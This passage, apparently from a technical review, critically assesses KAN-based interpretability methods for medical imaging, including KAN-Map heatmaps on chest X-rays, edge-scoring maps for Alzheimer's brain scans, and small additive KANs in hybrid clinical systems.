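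In medical imaging, a doctor wants to know which part of an image led to a diagnosis. In *KANEx*, Shailya, Ravi and colleagues (2026) took a standard image network trained on chest X-rays, kept it fixed, and replaced only its last stage, the classifier, with a two-layer KAN. Their method, KAN-Map, produces a heatmap for a disease by passing the image network's features at each location through the KAN and recording the score for that disease.

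One test compared KAN-Map with Grad-CAM, a common gradient-based method, by measuring how much the model's confidence changed when the highlighted areas were removed or restored. On the three KANs attached to a ResNet, a standard image network, KAN-Map scored 9.1 to 9.8 and Grad-CAM scored 3.1 to 5.6 (higher is better). KAN-Map therefore seems to identify more accurately which areas affected these models.

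It was much less successful at locating the disease. The researchers scored each heatmap by dividing the area it shared with a box around the abnormality by the total area the two covered, so a perfect match scores 1. KAN-Map scored 0.077 to 0.079 for KANs attached to a vision transformer, compared with 0.066 for Grad-CAM on the original transformer. The score improved by almost a fifth, but the overlap is still only about 8%.

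Shailya and colleagues credit the readable splines for these results, but KAN-Map does not require anyone to look at a spline. The same procedure would work with an MLP classifier, which can also score the features at each location. They did not report a comparison with an MLP, so it is unclear how much the KAN contributed. The KAN's inputs are also unnamed features from the fixed image network, so plotting its curves would not connect those features to anything a radiologist recognises.

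In the system's last step, a language model writes a report from the X-ray, the heatmap and the predicted diagnosis. It is instructed to explain how the findings support that diagnosis, but it does not receive the edge functions. The report can therefore sound convincing without describing how the classifier reached its answer. Shailya and colleagues plan to have clinicians evaluate the system but have not yet done so.

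Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks in Neuroimaging*, use the edges more directly. They trained KANs to recognise Alzheimer's disease in brain scans from three public collections, with accuracies of 82% to 93%. Their method scores each edge function and combines the scores along every path from an input to the output. This produces a single map of important brain regions for the whole model, without needing further data after training. The map highlighted several regions that earlier research had linked to the disease.

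That is encouraging, and it takes advantage of the KAN's structure. But the method reduces each curve to a single score, so the map shows which regions affect the model's output but not how the output changes as a region gets brighter or darker. The original promise was that users could read this from the curves.

*KAN 2.0* also had to add an attribution score that works backwards from the output. Without it, a user can't tell from a bold curve in a KAN diagram alone whether that curve affects the prediction.

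### Small KANs inside larger systems

KANs may still have a more modest use. Barez and colleagues treat interpretability as a matter of degree, and a model that is easier to analyse can be useful even if nobody understands all of it. Alves and Vicente recommend KANs with a small basis as experimental models for studying what feed-forward layers learn. Researchers can measure every function in these models exactly and test the effect of a deletion, without claiming that the whole network is readable.

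KANs with few, named inputs can help users more. Erdmann and colleagues conclude that small KANs may be easier to interpret, with only a moderate loss of performance. For clinical data, Almodóvar and colleagues combine the curves of their additive KAN with a search for the most similar patients, so a doctor can compare a prediction with actual cases. These models avoid most of the language model's problems because their inputs are things like age and insulin, and they have few enough curves to look at.

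In a hybrid system, a large image network could estimate a few quantities that doctors already use, such as the size of the heart, and a small additive KAN could turn them into a risk score. A doctor could then see exactly how each quantity affects the score and correct a curve that looks wrong. The image network would remain opaque, so someone would have to check its estimates against manual measurements.
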